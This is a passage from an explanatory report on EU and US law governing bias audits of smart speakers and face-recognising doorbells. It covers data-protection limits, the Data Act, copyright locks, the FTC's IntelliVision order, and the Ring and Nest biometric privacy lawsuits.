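| Technical limits on reuse, and measures such as pseudonyms | It cannot add the answers to advertising profiles |
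| Strict, documented access | Only authorised staff can see who belongs to which group |
| No transfer to other parties and no access for them | An outside auditor probably cannot receive the data |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends | It may need to ask people again to check whether a gap has returned |
| A record of why the data were necessary | It has to justify each use in writing |

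The ban on transfers also makes it hard to leave group data with a trusted third party. In January, the EU's data protection bodies recommended that such data be processed only when strictly necessary and with robust safeguards, as the National Law Review reported. The final text requires both. Article 4a also states that it does not oblige anyone to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category.

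A manufacturer can avoid these conditions by asking volunteers for explicit consent, which is a separate justification under data protection law. This favours recruiting a panel of households over collecting group labels for every customer. Inferring ethnic origin from faces or voices is riskier. The AI Act prohibits systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, although it allows the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets. A company that labelled its test recordings could probably rely on this exception, but one that estimated the ethnicity of every visitor at the door might breach the Act, even if it was trying to comply with it.

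### What the Data Act gives owners

Outsiders need data to use any of these permissions, and the EU's Data Act gives owners of connected products a way to supply some of it. The EU adopted the Act in 2023, and it has applied since 12 September 2025. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, so the rules described here are from the original text.

Someone who owns, rents or leases a connected product can ask the company for the data its use generates, as long as the company can retrieve it without disproportionate effort. The user can also tell the company to send the data to someone else, such as a university. A non-profit research organisation pays no more than the cost of providing the data. Products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must make such data directly accessible to the user where relevant and technically feasible.

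The Act covers raw data and data that a company has cleaned or formatted to make them usable, along with the information needed to interpret them. Its recitals exclude information that a company infers or derives with complex proprietary algorithms. For a fairness audit this is a serious limitation:

| Data from the home | Does the Data Act cover them? |
|---|---|
| Time of a button press, motion reading or change in a lamp's state | Yes, if readily available |
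| Instruction that an assistant sends to a connected lamp | Yes, as data from using the lamp |
| General question to an assistant, unrelated to a connected product | No |
| Voice recording or doorbell video | Unclear, because the recitals exclude recorded content |
| Transcript, confidence score or name attached to a face | Probably not, as these are a model's outputs |

An owner could therefore show that a lamp stayed off after a command but might not get the transcript that shows why. People can request the transcript using their right of access under data protection law, which also covers personal data that a company has inferred about them. A guest has this right too, but the company may be unable to find the guest's commands in someone else's account. The company can give an owner data about other residents only if data protection law allows it.

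### Copyright and locked devices

Section 1201 of US copyright law can obstruct researchers who want to examine a device's software, because it prohibits people from bypassing technical locks that protect copyrighted works. The Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions every three years. The October 2024 exemptions, which run until October 2027, let researchers bypass locks on lawfully acquired devices to look in good faith for security flaws. They may not cover fairness audits, because a high error rate for one accent is not in itself a security flaw.

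In the same round, researchers sought an exemption for testing generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian refused on the advice of the Copyright Office, which found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over accounts and online services, not from the ban on bypassing locks.

Laws against bypassing digital locks do little to obstruct audits of a cloud-based speaker. A researcher who unlocked the device could study the wake-word detector but not the speech recogniser, which runs on the company's servers. Researchers can play recordings to the speaker, or observe its encrypted traffic on their own router, without bypassing a lock. The company's terms of use may still prohibit automated testing and allow it to close the auditor's accounts. In the EU, the Software Directive lets lawful users observe, study and test a program while using it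 normally, but it does not oblige a company to keep an account open.

### The IntelliVision case

In the US, the clearest case about bias in a home product concerned advertising. The Federal Trade Commission's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) describes face-recognition software in the 2GIG Edge home security system and the Elan Intelligent Touch Panel, which controls smart-home features. Both products come from IntelliVision's parent company, Nice North America. Residents registered their faces and scanned them to gain access. With such a panel, a false non-match shuts out a resident and a false match can let in a stranger.

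The Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, made three accusations:

| IntelliVision's claim | The FTC's allegation |
|---|---|
| Among the highest accuracy on the market, with training on millions of faces | Not in the top hundred algorithms that NIST tested, and trained on images of about 100,000 people plus altered copies |
| "Zero gender or racial bias" | Substantially different false match and false non-match rates by sex and race |
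| Photos and videos cannot fool it | Not enough evidence |

IntelliVision settled, and the order bans it from misrepresenting its software's accuracy, its performance across genders, ethnicities and skin tones, or its ability to detect fakes. It may make claims about accuracy or lack of bias only if it already has competent and reliable testing to support them. It must keep records of the dates, methods and results of those tests, the number and sources of the images and people, any changes to lighting or angle, and any demographic data it collected. It must also keep any evidence that contradicts the results.

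The Federal Trade Commission received no public comments and approved the final order by five votes to none. The law firm Hunton gives the approval date as 13 January 2025. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions, and each violation can cost up to $51,744.

Andrew Ferguson, then one of the commissioners, supported the case but did not want it to settle the meaning of "bias". He argued in a separate statement that unequal error rates are only one possible definition, and that others might consider the developer's intentions or diligence. But IntelliVision had not said which definition it meant, so it needed evidence for every reasonable reading, including equal rates of both types of error across groups (equalized odds).

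No finite test can prove a gap of exactly zero. Suppose a panel rejects 2% of genuine attempts in each of two groups, with 1,000 independent attempts per group. The estimated gap is zero, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points either way. A company could use this result to support the claim "no gap larger than two points in our test", but "zero bias" would overstate the result.

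The order does not require monitoring. If IntelliVision stopped making claims about accuracy and bias, it would not have to run any of these tests. The order comes closest to requiring monitoring in its rule that the company must have evidence for a claim when it makes it. If IntelliVision kept advertising equal accuracy after replacing its model, tests of the old model might no longer be enough.

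The FTC has acted against the use of face recognition as well as claims about it. In December 2023 it announced a settlement that banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years. It alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable measures to prevent harm to customers in hundreds of stores. A home camera company that ignored obvious misidentifications might face a similar accusation, but a case brought after the harm is a weak substitute for a rule requiring measurement. NIST AI 800-4, the account of monitoring problems described earlier, imposes no duty either.

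### The lawsuits over Ring and Nest

Bystanders have turned to privacy law instead. *Charles Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc. and Ring LLC* (Hecht Partners, 2026), a proposed class action filed on 1 June in a federal court in Washington state, alleges that Ring cameras collected a Virginia resident's facial data when he visited friends and relatives. The case is now called *Ortega v. Amazon.com Inc. and Ring LLC*, according to Hagens Berman, a law firm for the plaintiffs.

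The suit is about consent, but the complaint also quotes Ring's own warning that "misidentification can occur" and asserts that face recognition regularly misidentifies women and people of colour. The NIST results showed that differences in error rates between demographic groups vary greatly from one algorithm to another, so this general claim does not establish how often Ring's system makes mistakes.

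Amazon and Ring asked the court in September to dismiss the case. They argue that the plaintiffs have not shown that the cameras processed the plaintiffs' own faces, and that they cannot use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers did not authorise (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*). It is hard for a visitor to prove that a camera scanned their face, because the evidence is in Ring's systems and the owner's app, and the visitor can see neither.

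Google faces similar claims. Virginia residents have sued it in a California federal court, according to Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection*. Levine's *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* (2026) reported in October that the court had combined three suits into *In re Nest Privacy Litigation*, that an amended complaint was due on 19 October, and that there was no settlement.

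Ring told EFF that it processed faces in the cloud, although SmarterArticles, relaying CNET, later described the companies as saying that the data stay on the device. Ring also said that it deletes an unnamed person's profile if the camera does not detect that person again within the owner's video storage period (30 to 180 days). The profile of a courier who comes every week could therefore last indefinitely. When EFF asked whether it would seek consent from anyone other than camera owners, Ring replied that it expected customers to obey the law and reminded them in the app that they might need consent.

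### How consent rules limit measurement

Ring has not offered Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas or the city of Portland, Oregon, according to the complaint, which cites *The Washington Post*. Google has also switched off its version in Illinois. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to inform people in writing and obtain a written release before it collects a scan of their face geometry. People can sue for violations, and a doorbell company cannot easily get a written release from every courier who comes to a customer's door.

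Because the companies don't offer the feature in Illinois, it can't misname bystanders there, but there is also no Illinois data on its errors. A national error rate would therefore describe only the places where the feature is available. The Act also covers voiceprints and has no exception for bias testing. If a speaker's manufacturer grouped Illinois residents by voice, as Amazon's researchers did with Alexa users, it might need written releases from guests as well as customers.

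Even where Familiar Faces is available, Ring's privacy promises limit what the company can measure. Ring told EFF that it does not use the feature's biometric data "for model training or algorithm purposes". Taken literally, this would rule out using visitors' faces to compare error rates between groups.

A privacy advocate can reasonably object to relaxing such limits, because a company would have to check who real visitors were and record or infer their ethnicity in order to compare groups. That could harm visitors more than a doorbell occasionally getting their name wrong. The opposing argument is that a company that never examines real visits may not know whom its doorbell misidentifies.

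The paid testers suggested earlier can resolve much of this conflict for false matches. Suppose 100 people from one group sign a release and approach a test doorbell, and another 100 from the same group let the company enrol their faces as residents. Comparing every visitor with every resident gives 10,000 comparisons without recording any passers-by. The company should expect about 50 false matches at a false match rate of 1 in 200, and fewer than one at 1 in 16,000. The comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same faces, but the company could still easily detect a difference that large. The test would not measure how often doorbells in actual use misidentify couriers.

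### One speaker and one doorbell

The table shows how these rules apply to an ordinary smart speaker and to a doorbell that names visitors. It assumes that the doorbell counts as remote biometric identification in the EU.

| | Smart speaker | Doorbell that names visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Who must monitor in the EU? | Nobody under the AI Act | The provider, from 2 December 2027, unless the model was already on sale and has not changed significantly |
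| Who must monitor in the US? | Nobody under a general federal duty | Nobody under a general federal duty |
| Who may inspect in the EU? | Market surveillance and data protection authorities, within their powers | The same authorities, and equality bodies can request documents |
| Who may inspect in the US? | The FTC, in an investigation | The FTC, and possibly plaintiffs through a court |
| Who must be told what in the EU? | Users, that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Authorities, about serious incidents, and visitors, about the use of their data |
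| Who must be told what in the US? | Nobody, about a gap | In Illinois, anyone whose face the company wants to scan, before it does so |

If a company builds an assistant on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office, rather than a national authority, usually supervises it. The office has the power to request information, inspect premises and impose fines. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, have to request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. The AI Act gives universities and consumer groups no comparable right.

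The doorbell's owner has few duties under the AI Act, because the Act does not treat people who use a system for purely personal purposes as deployers. Data protection law may still apply to an owner whose camera films the street. A misidentification that breached EU law protecting fundamental rights could count as a serious incident, which the provider would have to report to the authorities, but the Act does not require the provider to tell the courier that the doorbell announced the wrong name.
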